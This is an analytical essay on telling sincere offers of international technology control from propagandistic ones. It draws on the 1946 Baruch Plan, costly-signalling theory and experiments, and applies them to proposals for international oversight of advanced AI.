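# Telling sincere from propagandistic offers to put a powerful technology under international control

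## What would make an offer of international control sincere?

International control means placing a technology, or its dangerous parts, under rules, inspection or ownership by an international body. The best-known proposal is the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to put the dangerous parts of atomic energy under a United Nations agency. The Soviet Union did not accept, and historians still disagree about how much the Americans wanted it to accept. In recent years the heads of AI companies and several governments have called for similar control of artificial intelligence.

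An offer of international control is hard to judge because its maker can propose generous terms while hoping for a refusal. According to a Cold War text that the Nautilus Institute (2012) put online, Washington and Moscow routinely made public proposals that they knew the other could not accept, then accused each other of intransigence. Nobody in the West had access to the Politburo's discussions, so informed Western observers disagreed about whether Soviet leaders would make the concessions that an agreement required.

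The political scientist Eric Min gives an example in *Words of War*, a study of negotiation between warring states. In the autumn of 1948, the Israeli delegation at the United Nations helped draft a Security Council resolution that called on the armies to return to earlier lines and arrange a peace. Israel was advancing and seemed to have little to gain from the resolution. Its delegates expected the Arab states to reject it, which they did. International criticism shifted to the Arab states while Israel kept advancing.

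### What "sincere" can mean

A sincere offer can mean one that the speaker believes in, or one that the government or company behind the speaker would carry out. People sometimes use the word more loosely for an offer whose terms are fair. An offer can be sincere in any one of these senses without being sincere in the others.

Suppose that one country leads the world in building viruses to order, and that this frightens its neighbours. Its foreign minister proposes that an international agency take over the laboratories. She has wanted this for years and means what she says. But the army pays for half of the laboratories, and the cabinet will side with the army against any agreement that results. Suppose instead that an ambassador reads out the same proposal but privately thinks it foolish. Parliament has already passed the necessary law and set aside the money, so the agency will get the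 laboratories whatever the ambassador thinks.

Fairness is also separate from sincerity. The same country might offer to open its laboratories in ten years if its neighbours close theirs now. It might fully intend to keep that bargain, and would keep it, but the terms are unfair and the neighbours would be unwise to sign. A company that makes the viruses might make a fair but insincere offer by publishing a model treaty with equal duties for everyone when its directors have already agreed to move abroad if any government adopts it.

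A party can fail to carry out a commitment it made sincerely. American and Turkish representatives signed a treaty of amity and commerce at Lausanne in August 1923, but the US Senate declined to ratify it. A company can also be overruled by its own government. Gabriel Accascina, a former official of the UN Development Programme, wrote in a July 2026 opinion piece that the US government used an export-control order to take the AI company Anthropic's most capable model offline, then two weeks later allowed its release to roughly a hundred American institutions. He attributed both decisions to the White House. A company in that position might sincerely want to let international inspectors into its buildings but be unable to do so.

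### The test of acceptance

An offer is sincere if the state or company making it would carry it out once the other side accepted, regardless of what its spokesperson believes. A propagandistic offer is made for the effect of making it, by a state or company that expects or prefers refusal or would not carry it out. Positioning, a broader term, means using an offer to gain advantage in opinion, regulation or diplomacy, whether or not the maker would carry it out, so a sincere offer can also be positioning.

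The working test is therefore a single question: would the maker carry out the offer if the other side said yes?

Min defines sincerity slightly differently. Negotiation is sincere when the parties want an agreement, and insincere when at least one of them wants something else, such as to gain time or shift blame. He insists that sincerity describes intentions, not results, and that it can change. In July 1919, five months into their war, Polish and Soviet representatives met and failed to settle. They then arranged to meet again in secret, under cover of Red Cross prisoner exchanges, which suggests that neither had come only for show. Thirteen months later, during the battle for Warsaw, the two governments met in Minsk, and each set preconditions it expected the other to reject. Failure is also weak evidence about intentions. Min counts 189 rounds of talks across 92 wars between 1823 and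 2003, and *Words of War* reports that only 49 of them led directly to the end of the fighting. Peacetime arms talks take place under less hostile conditions, but many honest attempts at those fail as well.

The test here is conduct, where Min asks about aims, because the recipient has to live with what the offering government does. If that government would prefer a refusal but would honour an acceptance, the recipient can simply accept.

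The test has weaknesses. When the other side refuses, nobody observes what the maker would have done, so the answer has to come from indirect evidence. A maker can also pass the test easily by attaching a condition that the other side could never meet. It would carry out the offer if the other side accepted, but it knows that this will not happen. The terms of an offer are therefore evidence of what its maker expected, even though fairness and sincerity are different things. The foreign minister whose cabinet would block her fails the test, although it would be harsh to call her proposal propaganda. That distinction would matter little to neighbours who had closed their own laboratories relying on her proposal.

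### Why mixed motives are normal

Sincere offers rarely come from pure motives. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) trace the American debate over atomic energy in the 1940s and find that supporters of international control ranged from idealists to cynics, who often backed the same plan. The Baruch Plan drew on a report by experts who seem to have believed that their scheme would work. James Byrnes, the Secretary of State who commissioned that report, wanted among other things to keep atomic diplomacy inside his department and away from Congress. Other officials calculated that negotiating would address public fear of the bomb, and that the Soviet Union would be blamed if the talks failed.

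Individuals also changed their positions. In December 1944 Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, advised against giving the Soviet Union any atomic information without a real concession in return. By September 1945 he was urging a covenant among the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union, under which the Soviets would refrain from atomic development and the West would share the peaceful uses and promise not to use the bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that his approaching retirement may have contributed to his change of position, since the proposal offered him a legacy at little personal risk. That is plausible, though he had also grown more worried about the bomb itself.

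States can also have mixed motives for proposing arms control. According to the Encyclopedia.com entry *Arms Control*, Russia and later the Soviet Union usually lagged in military technology and often proposed banning weapons they did not yet have, while the United States, usually ahead, often proposed freezing the existing balance. Both kinds of proposal favored the country making them. The two superpowers did sign treaties with each other, but Cameron (2020) argues in *What History Can Teach* that they also used arms control to contain challenges to their joint dominance of the international system.

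Self-interest does not separate sincere offers from false ones, and it may even count in an offer's favour. Some Western observers described in the Nautilus Institute text thought that Soviet leaders wanted agreements in order to hold back American technology and make their own military planning easier. Those selfish reasons for proposing a treaty are also reasons for keeping it. A recipient should probably be more suspicious of an offer that appears to bring its maker nothing except public approval.

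### Trusting a false offer and dismissing a real one

The recipient has to act without knowing whether the offer is sincere, so it risks trusting a false offer or dismissing a real one.

Misplaced trust mainly harms the recipient of a false offer, which slows its own programme or reveals its secrets while the state that made the offer carries on and gets credit for goodwill. Both sides saw this danger in 1946. As Zaidi and Dafoe describe it, the Americans risked slowing their bomb programme and giving away technical and strategic information, including how few bombs they had. The Soviets risked showing inspectors the location of mines and plants that the United States might then attack. Such losses are hard to reverse. In August 1945 the US government published the Smyth Report, an official account of how it had built the bomb. The Soviet secret police had it translated and printed in 30,000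 copies, and it helped the Soviet programme. The report was not a concession in negotiations, but a state is equally unable to take back knowledge it discloses under an agreement.

Dismissing a sincere offer hurts both sides, as well as countries that had no say in the decision. Larson (1997), in *Trust and Missed Opportunities in International Relations*, defines a missed opportunity as a situation in which there was at least one alternative that the parties preferred, or would have preferred, to no agreement. By this definition, a country that rejects a sincere offer on ruinous terms has made no mistake, because it is better off without the agreement. Dismissal is an error only when the side making the offer would have kept its word and the recipient would have gained by accepting, or when serious bargaining would have led to terms that both preferred.

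The world had fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947 and more than 10,000 nuclear weapons by 1959. This growth shows how much can be at stake in negotiations over international control, but it does not show that a good agreement was possible in 1946. Zaidi and Dafoe think the talks would have failed for several independent reasons, including Stalin's commitment to getting his own bomb.

The two errors also differ in how easy they are to detect. A government that trusts a false offer tends to find out, and its domestic opponents will tell the voters. But if it dismisses a sincere offer, it may never learn of its mistake, because it never tried accepting. Officials worried about their careers therefore have reason to lean towards suspicion. Larson adds that domestic political structures often encourage leaders to promote distrust of a foreign enemy, because this helps legitimize their rule. One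 remedy in the same article is a series of small agreements that let each side test the other's good faith at limited risk.

### The nuclear background

Most of the evidence about such offers comes from the early atomic age. The United States was the only country with the atomic bomb from its first test in July 1945 until the Soviet test of August 1949. Americans disagreed about how long this monopoly would last. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran wartime science policy, warned in September 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. Leslie Groves, the general in charge of the bomb project, usually said it would take twenty. International control would have seemed a small sacrifice to an official who believed Bush and expected the lead to vanish soon, but a large one to an official who believed Groves and expected two decades of supremacy.

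Any system of control has had to cover the civilian nuclear industry as well as bombs, because reactors and bombs use the same fissile materials. These are chiefly uranium-235 and plutonium, whose atoms split when neutrons strike them and release more neutrons. A reactor keeps this chain reaction steady to produce heat, while a bomb lets it grow uncontrolled in an instant. Bombs generally need purer material, but a plant that enriches uranium for fuel can keep enriching it, and a uranium-fuelled reactor makes plutonium as it runs. The American planners of 1946 placed much hope in "denaturing", mixing into the fuel another isotope that would spoil it for weapons and could not be separated out chemically. They acknowledged in their own report that a large engineering effort could remove it. Other scientists soon attacked the idea as impractical, and it has not proved workable since.

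The first negotiations took place in the UN Atomic Energy Commission, which the General Assembly created in January 1946. The commission's job was to study the problem and work out proposals, and it had no reactors or inspectors of its own. According to the US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, the Soviet Union agreed in Moscow in December 1945 to accept the commission on condition that it answer to the Security Council on security matters. The Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council, whereas most members of the General Assembly leaned towards the United States. The commission heard the American and Soviet plans in June 1946, and for the next six months neither side showed any willingness to change its position.

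The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, promotes civil nuclear energy and inspects nuclear material, but only where a state has agreed to let it in. Accascina stresses that its staff work inside the facilities that handle the material, and so give countries without nuclear programmes an assurance that they could not get on their own. The IAEA's powers are much narrower than those of the agency that the Americans proposed in 1946, which would have owned or managed the dangerous plants itself. The IAEA has no force of its own and cannot make a nuclear-armed state disarm. If it finds a state in breach, it can report this to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a response.

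AI differs from nuclear technology in ways that matter for any proposed "IAEA for AI", an international body that would inspect, audit or limit the most advanced AI development. Zaidi and Dafoe's 2021 comparison notes that private companies do most AI development, whereas states owned and paid for early nuclear work. AI is also already in use across the economy, so controls would affect far more ordinary business. Verification is harder too, because other countries can detect a nuclear test or a missile deployment from outside, and controlling the nuclear supply chain disrupts relatively little industry. Britain and the United States have institutes that test advanced models before release, but according to Accascina they rely on voluntary agreements with the companies, and no multilateral body has staff who can examine a laboratory's work. Zaidi and Dafoe add that once a country can retaliate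 after any attack, further nuclear weapons do little to improve its position. They saw no comparable plateau for AI, so a leader who accepted limits on it could be giving up more.

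## Which signals are hard for an insincere government to send?

Signalling theory concerns how much a government's words and acts reveal about its intentions. Economists developed it in the 1970s, and political scientists have since applied it to threats, alliances and disarmament. Its central idea is that an act is evidence of sincerity only if an insincere government would have been less likely to do it than a sincere one.

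### Cheap talk

Cheap talk is a statement that a speaker can make without sacrifice or risk, so sincere and insincere speakers can both make it. Most speeches in favour of disarmament are cheap talk, since governments that want disarmament and governments that only want applause will both give them. Trager (2024) points out in *Multi-Dimensional Diplomacy* that between bitter adversaries, even a threat may change nobody's mind if it is cheap talk.

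Talk alone can still sometimes change what another government believes. Trager (2024), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, describes a case in which German diplomats privately gave Russia a noncommittal statement of their country's position. Russia concluded that Germany was more willing to fight for Austria than it had thought, although German leaders had spent nothing and had not staked their reputation with their own public.

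Statements can also have hidden disadvantages for the government that makes them. *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder 2026) discusses a model in which two states bargain over two issues at once. A state that admits to caring less about one issue gives up its chance of concessions there, which makes its claim to care about the other more believable. A government proposing arms control could try something similar by saying openly which weapons it intends to keep. But Yoder thinks such admissions work mainly between states that already know they are in conflict. A hostile state posing as a friendly one has a strong incentive to lie about which issues matter to it.

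### What a signal has to cost

Suppose that a government loses *c* by taking an action, that an insincere government would gain *b* from being believed, and that a sincere one would gain *B*. The action fully separates the two only if *c* is greater than *b* and no greater than *B*. An insincere government will also take the action if *c* is less than *b*, and a sincere one won't take it if *c* is greater than *B*.

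Suppose a government offers to open its missile factories to inspection. If it is insincere, it gains 5 units from being believed, because its rivals will slow their own programmes for a while. If it is sincere, it gains 8, because it gets a treaty that it wants. Rivals learn nothing from a gesture that sacrifices 3 units, because either kind of government would make it, and neither kind would make a gesture that sacrifices 9. A gesture that sacrifices 6 is worthwhile only for the sincere government. If the insincere government gained 8 and the sincere one 5, no gesture would be worthwhile only for the sincere one.

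Yoder stresses that a credible signal must be damaging to a dishonest sender but need not be damaging to an honest one. Letting inspectors into a warehouse on an hour's notice does a government little harm if the warehouse holds grain, but a great deal if it holds undeclared missiles. These signals are the best ones to look for because a sincere government has no good reason to withhold them.

Generous terms alone do not make an offer hard for an insincere government to send. The government gives up what it offered only if the other side accepts, so its expected loss is the size of the sacrifice multiplied by the chance of acceptance. If it offers to give up something worth 100 and the chance of acceptance is 2%, its expected loss is only 2. An insincere government can therefore offer generous terms with little risk by adding a joker, a clause that the other side is sure to refuse.

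### How much evidence is enough

Governments differ in what they stand to gain, so in practice a costly act deters most insincere governments, not all of them. What matters then is how often each kind would do it. Suppose a recipient starts out thinking there is a 30% chance that an offer is sincere. The offering country's president gives a warm speech about peace. The recipient reckons that 80% of sincere leaders would give such a speech and 60% of insincere ones would too. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the new estimate:

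(0.30 × 0.80) / (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.60) = 0.24 / 0.66 ≈ 36%

Now suppose that the president instead does something that 80% of sincere leaders would do but only 10% of insincere ones, such as admitting foreign inspectors before any treaty exists. The estimate rises much further:

(0.30 × 0.80) / (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.10) = 0.24 / 0.31 ≈ 77%

Sincere leaders are equally likely to do either thing. The whole difference comes from how many insincere leaders would do it.

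Whether 77% is enough depends on what the recipient could win or lose. Let *p* be the probability that the offer is sincere, *G* the gain from taking a risky first step if it is, and *L* the loss if it is not. The step is worth taking when *pG* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*, which is the same as saying:

*p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*)

If the loss would be three times the gain (*L* = 3 and *G* = 1), the recipient needs to be 75% confident that the offer is sincere. The inspectors raise its confidence just above that threshold, while the speech leaves its confidence far below. A recipient that is 70% confident would be right to refuse, even though it thinks the offer is probably sincere. It could also look for a smaller first step. If the loss only equalled the gain, the threshold would be 50%.

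An insincere president who has given one speech about peace will readily give six more, so the later speeches add almost no evidence. Counting all seven as fresh evidence, each as informative as the first, would raise the estimate from 30% to 76% and wrongly appear to justify the step. Acts that require a real sacrifice can overlap in the same way. If a government closes a plant, announces the closure at the United Nations and invites journalists to watch, its rivals still have evidence of only one closure. Signals are closer to independent when an insincere government would need a separate reason to send each one.

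### Four ways of paying

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways to send a costly signal. A leader can tie hands, by arranging to suffer later for breaking a commitment, or sink costs, by incurring them immediately. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that these are only two of four possible combinations, because a cost can fall now or later, and it can be fixed or depend on what the sender does.

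*Tying hands* means accepting a penalty that the sender will suffer only if it breaks its word. For example, a prime minister might tell voters that she will resign if she has not destroyed the country's chemical weapons by a certain date.

A sender pays *sunk costs* up front and cannot recover them. For example, a government could build laboratories and housing for foreign inspectors before negotiations begin, and it would not get the money back if the talks collapsed.

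*Installment costs* are future costs that the sender must bear whether or not it keeps its other promises. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives sustained verification as an example. A state that hosts inspectors for twenty years accepts interrupted work and some loss of secrecy every year. However, it may be able to expel the inspectors in year three, in which case some further penalty is needed to deter it from doing so.

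*Reducible costs* are costs that the sender incurs up front and can recover through its later conduct. In Quek's example, which concerns threats, a state that builds bomb shelters benefits from the expense only if it fights. In arms control, a state could hand its enriched uranium to an international agency, which would return it as reactor fuel as long as the state kept to the agreement.

Quek tested all four on 1,707 American adults in December 2017. Each read that Country X had threatened war over territory, and that the threat had cost it 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant "extremely costly". They rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

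| Kind of cost | When X pays | Depends on X's later conduct? | Average rating at cost 0 | At cost 2 | At cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now | No | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | Later | Yes | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | Later | No | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | Now | Yes | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

Small payments did not make X more credible unless X could recover them. For the other three kinds of payment, ratings were slightly lower at cost 2 than at cost 0, though the differences could be chance. Small payments might fail because, as Fearon had suggested, a half-hearted signal may show that the sender lacks the will to send a bigger one. A government's token cut in its arsenal could fail for the same reason.

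I would not rely heavily on these numbers. When the cost is zero, the four scenarios describe the same situation in different words, yet their average ratings range from 3.11 to 4.45. The wording alone therefore changed ratings more than raising the cost from 0 to 10 did for three of the four kinds. The participants were also judging threats by imaginary countries, and people may judge an offer to disarm differently.

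Most real signals mix several kinds of cost. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, points out that mobilizing an army costs money and also improves the odds of winning, so it both sinks costs and ties hands. Governments can still bluff in his model. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, similarly treats international institutions as both commitments and costly signals. When judging an offer, it helps to break the signal into its parts and ask what a government planning to cheat would lose on each.

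### Signals and indices

The political scientist Robert Jervis distinguished signals from indices in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970). A signal is a statement or act whose meaning depends on an understanding between the parties, such as a government recalling its ambassador. An index is something that observers treat as evidence because they think it is tied to the sender's capabilities or intentions. A foreign minister's proposal to ban a missile is a signal, while the defence ministry's five-year order for parts for the same missile is an index, which suggests that the ministry does not expect the ban to happen.

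Jervis was puzzled that states took signals so seriously. Quek quotes him as saying that President Kennedy's moves in the Berlin crisis of 1961 "were cheap" and did little for the American military position. Jervis also thought the naval blockade of Cuba in 1962 could have been a bluff. Quek replies that Kennedy was making sacrifices Jervis had not counted. For instance, he evacuated the families of American personnel from the base at Guantanamo, which would have reduced American losses in a war. Soviet military intelligence also reported that Washington had ordered hospitals to prepare for casualties, and Khrushchev received that report shortly before he wrote to propose a settlement.

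The hospital order looks to me more like an index than a signal, since it was an instruction to American hospitals, not a message to Moscow. Such evidence is especially useful for judging offers of control, because a government that expects its offer to succeed should start to allow for that in its budgets, draft laws and military plans. But a government that knows which of its preparations foreigners are watching can stage them.

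### How large the first step should be

*Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd 2000) models how two wary states might build trust through their own conduct. Its central result is that trustworthy players can reassure each other if they are willing to run bigger risks for cooperation than untrustworthy players are. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) gives a two-round version. Each player is either benign or hostile and knows only its own type. Both choose simultaneously whether to cooperate or defect, see what the other did, and play again.

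A benign player gets 2 if both players cooperate and 1 if it defects while the other cooperates. These two payoffs are reversed for a hostile player, so it prefers to exploit a partner. Either kind loses 1 if it cooperates while the other player defects, and gets 0 if both defect.

Suppose the rounds carry equal stakes, each player thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the other is benign, and only benign players cooperate in the first round. A benign player who cooperates has a one-in-three chance of earning 2 in each round and a two-in-three chance of losing 1, which averages 2/3. Defecting would average only 1/3. A hostile player who pretends to be benign earns 1 in the first round and 2 in the second against a benign opponent, but loses 1 against a hostile one. That averages 1/3, while defecting straight away averages 2/3. So neither kind has a reason to change its behaviour, and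 the first round reveals whether each player is benign or hostile.

With these payoffs, the first round separates hostile players from benign ones when its stakes are between two-thirds and twice those of the second. If the first round is worth only a fifth as much as the second, the hostile player does better by pretending to be benign, because it gives up little now for a large prize later. If the first round is worth more than twice as much as the second, the benign player finds it too dangerous to cooperate.

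Kydd concluded that benign states can always find a suitable first step, however little they trust each other, because less trust only requires a smaller step. The mathematics is correct, but such a step could be hard to find in practice. If each side gives the other only a one-in-ten chance of being benign, the first step must be worth between 20% and 25% of the later stakes. No foreign ministry can measure the value of an inspection agreement that precisely.

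Yoder and Haynes had 321 people, nearly all of them undergraduates, play the game for small sums of money. Pairs of benign players were most likely to end up cooperating when the first step was medium-sized, as Kydd predicted. Cooperation was also better evidence that a player was benign when the stakes were higher. Benign players made less than 60% of the cooperative first moves at the lowest stakes, but nearly 85% at the highest. However, distrust prevented cooperation far more often than the model predicted. When players started with a one-in-three chance that the other was benign, 60% to 80% of benign pairs still ended in conflict, even when the first step was about the right size. If students who know the rules and the odds fail this often, governments that know neither will probably not do better. Larson's remedy of small agreements may still be the best available, but one small agreement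 is unlikely to be enough.

### Why reassuring a rival is harder than threatening one

Much of signalling theory grew out of the study of threats, but offers of international control are closer to reassurance. Yoder argues that reassurance works differently from threats and is usually harder.

A state that truly means to fight loses nothing by publicly vowing to do so, since it never expects to break the vow. Any weapons it buys to back up the threat will also be useful in the war. But a state that truly means to disarm usually has to give up some security to show it. If it cuts its missiles to reassure one neighbour, it also becomes weaker against all the others. Honest governments therefore hold back or send weak signals, which dishonest governments can easily copy.

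Yoder reasons that an arms control agreement shows good intentions only if it favours the other side, because a hostile state would gladly sign one that favoured itself. By this standard, the self-serving proposals that both superpowers made are very weak evidence of whether either was sincere. But even a sincere government, if it is prudent, hesitates to offer a treaty that favours its rival.

Tying hands is also less effective for assurances than for threats. Voters may punish a leader who backs down from a threat, but they have less reason to punish one who breaks a promise to a foreign adversary. In the experiments Yoder cites, public punishment was weaker for broken assurances than for abandoned threats, or absent. Allies might object to a broken promise, but only if they disapprove of the change and can risk falling out with the country that broke it.

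The recipient may also be unable to tell why a government is cooperating. A country that opens its civilian reactors to inspection may want to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, or it may want to sell reactors. In the second case, its good behaviour over reactors is no evidence of what it will do with its bombs.

Yoder claims that reassurance needs more favourable conditions, not that it is impossible. His argument also implies that if sincere governments often find costly signals too dangerous to send, the recipient should treat the absence of such signals as only weak evidence of bad faith. In the earlier example, 80% of sincere leaders admitted inspectors. If 30% did, and 10% of insincere leaders still did, a refusal would lower the estimated probability of sincerity only from 30% to 25%.

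### Why a technology leader is the hardest case

A technology leader has the most to give up under international control, and it may also have the most to gain by pretending to accept it. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) analyse an extreme case, in which the United States gets very powerful AI well before anyone else. They ask how the country could convince its rivals in advance that it would not use the AI to threaten their survival. A promise of restraint differs from an offer of shared control, but both require a state to make a commitment now about power it will hold later.

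Patell and Guest identify two obstacles. The *power shift problem* is that a promise credible today may not bind a party that later becomes much stronger. A penalty of ten billion dollars might deter a government now, but would matter little to it if its economy had grown tenfold. The *type shift problem* is that a signal of present intentions is a poor guide to future behavior if the leaders or their aims change. An election may bring in a new president, or a president who wanted restraint when the country was one power among several may want something else once dominance is within reach.

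The type shift problem can change whether a recipient should accept an offer. Suppose the recipient is 77% confident that the government is sincere and needs to be 75% confident to accept. If there is a 20% chance that the next election brings in a government that would abandon the policy, the chance that the promise survives the election drops to about 62%, ignoring the chance that a sincere government replaces an insincere one. The recipient should therefore refuse, even though the signal was accurate.

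The power shift problem undermines each of the four kinds of cost. Patell and Guest argue that sunk costs fail because an aggressive leader gains more from being believed than a restrained one does. Both want to avoid an attack by frightened rivals while they build the technology, but the aggressive leader will also be able to dominate those rivals afterwards. In the terms used earlier, *b* is now greater than *B*, so any sunk cost that deters the aggressive leader also deters the restrained one. Installment costs fail for the same reason. Tying hands could work in principle, but the penalty would have to outweigh everything the leader could win by breaking its word, and by then other countries may have lost the means to impose it. Reducible costs look better to Patell and Guest because a deposit held by someone else does not depend on angry voters or allies, though the deposit would still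 have to be enormous.

That leaves the *foreclosure guarantee*, a step that makes breaking a promise impossible or very hard, rather than just disadvantageous. A country that shipped all its plutonium abroad and filled its reactors with concrete would come close to one. No later government could make a plutonium bomb quickly, even if it wanted to, so the guarantee deals with both problems. But it is difficult to arrange. The recipient has to confirm that the known reactors are out of use and that there are no secret ones, and the second is much harder. The country also still has engineers who could build new reactors or find another route to a bomb. Patell and Guest see similar gaps for AI, where a system that refuses to design weapons might still help produce inventions, or later systems, that serve the same purpose. If the guarantee takes effect only at the end of a long sequence of steps,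 the leading country may also have a hidden veto, because it can stop before then.

Their conclusion is less pessimistic than this may suggest, because the extreme case assumes a rival that is certain of the worst. A real rival may doubt that the technology will bring dominance, that the leader wants dominance, or that the lead will last. To hold back from an attack, it needs only enough confidence to meet its own threshold, and several imperfect measures together might provide that. Regular diplomacy can also help with the type shift problem, because rivals hear from each new set of officials and can notice a change of aims.

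A government's promise is much easier to trust when its technological lead is likely to be short. Yoder notes that states worry less about the future intentions of a declining power, because they will become less vulnerable to it over time. Soviet leaders in 1945 could more easily have trusted an American promise that had to hold for four years, as long as Bush and Conant expected the lead to last, than one that had to hold for the twenty years Groves expected.

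### When recipients misread a costly act

All of this assumes that recipients notice what the sender gives up or risks and draw the right conclusion, which is doubtful. Kim's *Quick on the Draw* (2022), a survey experiment on a representative sample of the American public, found a negativity bias. People took other states' aggressive acts as evidence of deep hostility but were sceptical of cooperative ones. Experts also disagree about the same conduct. Yoder's *How credible are China's foreign policy signals?* describes optimists who believe China's cooperative acts and play down its assertive ones, and pessimists who do the opposite. A commentator in The Japan Times' *Decoding intentions behind AI* (2023) warns that restraint in a crisis, such as deciding not to deploy missiles, can look like abandonment.

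Laboratory evidence partly supports the doubters. People seem to respond to the cost of a signal, but less reliably than they should. In an earlier set of games by Quek, players with more resolve were more likely to sink costs, so the signal was informative, but other players gave way just as often without it as with it. Yoder and Haynes, however, found that their players became more trusting after a cooperative move when the move had been riskier to make.

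The risk of being misread also changes which signals governments send. Suppose the recipient will believe even a well-chosen signal only half the time. In the missile factory example, the sincere government's expected gain falls from 8 to 4 and the insincere government's from 5 to 2.5. A gesture costing 6 is no longer worth making for either government. A gesture costing 3, which used to reveal nothing, is now worthwhile only for the sincere government, so it reveals sincerity. A suspicious recipient should therefore expect smaller gestures from sincere governments and should not dismiss them for being small.

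A government that makes a sincere offer also risks looking weak. The recipient may decide that the sender is making concessions out of desperation, and hold out for more. Even if the recipient is right, a desperate sender has a selfish reason to keep the agreement for as long as its need lasts. The recipient would be mistaken to treat weakness as a sign of bad faith, or to assume that the same offer will still be there in a year. The risk of looking weak gives cautious governments another reason to say less than they mean.

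A signal can also harm its sender without showing sincerity. CSET warns that this harm can be accidental, and gives the example of American statements about "democratic AI", which may alienate partners who do not share those values. If a government did not foresee the harm, its statement does not show that it was willing to accept it. The recipient needs to know what the sender expected to lose at the time, and may not find out until the archives open.

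## What did the Baruch Plan signal in 1946?

On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch, a financier who had advised several presidents, presented the American plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission. He said that once a working system of control existed, the United States would stop making atomic bombs and dispose of those it had. Other governments could judge this offer by its text and by what the Americans did during the six months of talks that followed. Historians have since read many of the private papers and can check how well those public signals matched American intentions.

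### What Baruch changed

The plan grew out of the *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, which the State Department published in March 1946. Historians call it the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, after Under Secretary of State Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power agency. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer, wartime director of the Los Alamos laboratory, drafted most of it.

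Oppenheimer and his colleagues did not think inspection alone would work. If countries ran their own uranium plants, inspectors would have to guess what each country meant to do with the product. Oppenheimer's group therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own every uranium and thorium mine and run every plant capable of making bomb material. Any such plant run by a country would then be a violation in itself. The Authority would also spread its plants among several countries, so that no country would have all of them if the system collapsed.

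Baruch adopted most of this, but he refused to be a "messenger boy" for other people's report. His largest change was to enforcement. According to the Department of Energy, the report deliberately left out punishment to avoid suggesting distrust of the Soviet Union. Baruch demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" and listed five offences, from possessing a bomb to obstructing the Authority's work. He also wanted to stop the permanent members of the Security Council from using their vetoes to protect violators. The United States would have lost its veto in such cases too, but it had much less to fear from this because its allies dominated the Council.

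Baruch was also less definite about the mines. In his speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he wanted the Authority to bring the world's uranium and thorium "under its dominion", but he left the form of control to depend on the geology and economics of each deposit. He also asked for as little interference as possible with existing private and state arrangements. Zaidi and Dafoe write that he shifted responsibility for mining and refining to private industry, but the speech is vaguer than that.

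Baruch kept the Acheson-Lilienthal Report's order of steps, in which the United States would give up its bombs last. In one respect he promised more. The report had not specified when the United States would stop making bombs or what would happen to the existing ones. Baruch committed his government to ending production and disposing of the stockpile, but only after the controls were working and the punishments were in place.

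### Was the veto clause a joker?

The term "joker" comes from Spanier and Nogee's *The Politics of Disarmament* (1962). They argued that Cold War disarmament plans typically combined widely appealing proposals with at least one joker, a proposal the rival could not accept. The rival then had to reject the whole plan and take the blame.

Baruch's veto clause fits this description of a joker well, because the Soviets would hate it and it was of doubtful use to the United States. American officials knew how much the veto mattered to Moscow, which had protected it when agreeing to the commission six months earlier. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, cooperation in the United Nations would collapse with or without the clause. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, added that the other signatories would then be free to do whatever they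 thought necessary, including going to war.

Baruch did have a reason for the veto clause, though a poor one. He estimated that a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might produce a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, and he thought this left no time for debate. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that he misjudged the veto's importance, then oversold it to the American public, which made it hard for him to back down. The Soviet Union also objected to more than the veto clause. In July its delegate, Andrei Gromyko, declared the American proposals unacceptable "either as a whole or in their separate parts".

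The clause therefore worked as a joker because it gave Washington an easy way to blame Moscow, but the text does not show that Baruch included it for that purpose.

### Who gave up what, and when

Baruch left the exact stages for a later charter to settle. His speech and the earlier report imply roughly the following order.

| Step | What the Soviet Union gives up | What the United States gives up | What happens if a side withdraws at this point |
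|---|---|---|---|
| Talks in the commission | Almost nothing | Enough technical information to explain its proposals | Both keep nearly everything they had |
| Treaty ratified and Authority created | Its veto over punishment; free entry for the Authority's staff | The same, plus further technical information | The United States keeps its bombs and plants, and the Soviet Union keeps its programme |
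| Survey of uranium and thorium | The location and size of its deposits | The same, including ore it has secretly bought abroad | The United States keeps its bombs and knows where the Soviet ore is |
| Authority takes over mines and dangerous plants | Its mines and its unfinished bomb programme | Its mines and plants, in stages | The United States still has finished bombs, and the Soviet Union has none |
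| Controls and punishments fully working | Nothing more | Bomb production, existing bombs and its remaining know-how | Neither has bombs, but American engineers have built them before |

The United States could have stopped after the survey, which Zaidi and Dafoe call a "hidden U.S. veto". By then it would have known where the Soviet Union got its uranium, and it would still have held every bomb it had made. The Senate could also have stopped the plan before the survey by refusing to ratify the treaty, since Baruch made the whole offer subject to American constitutional processes.

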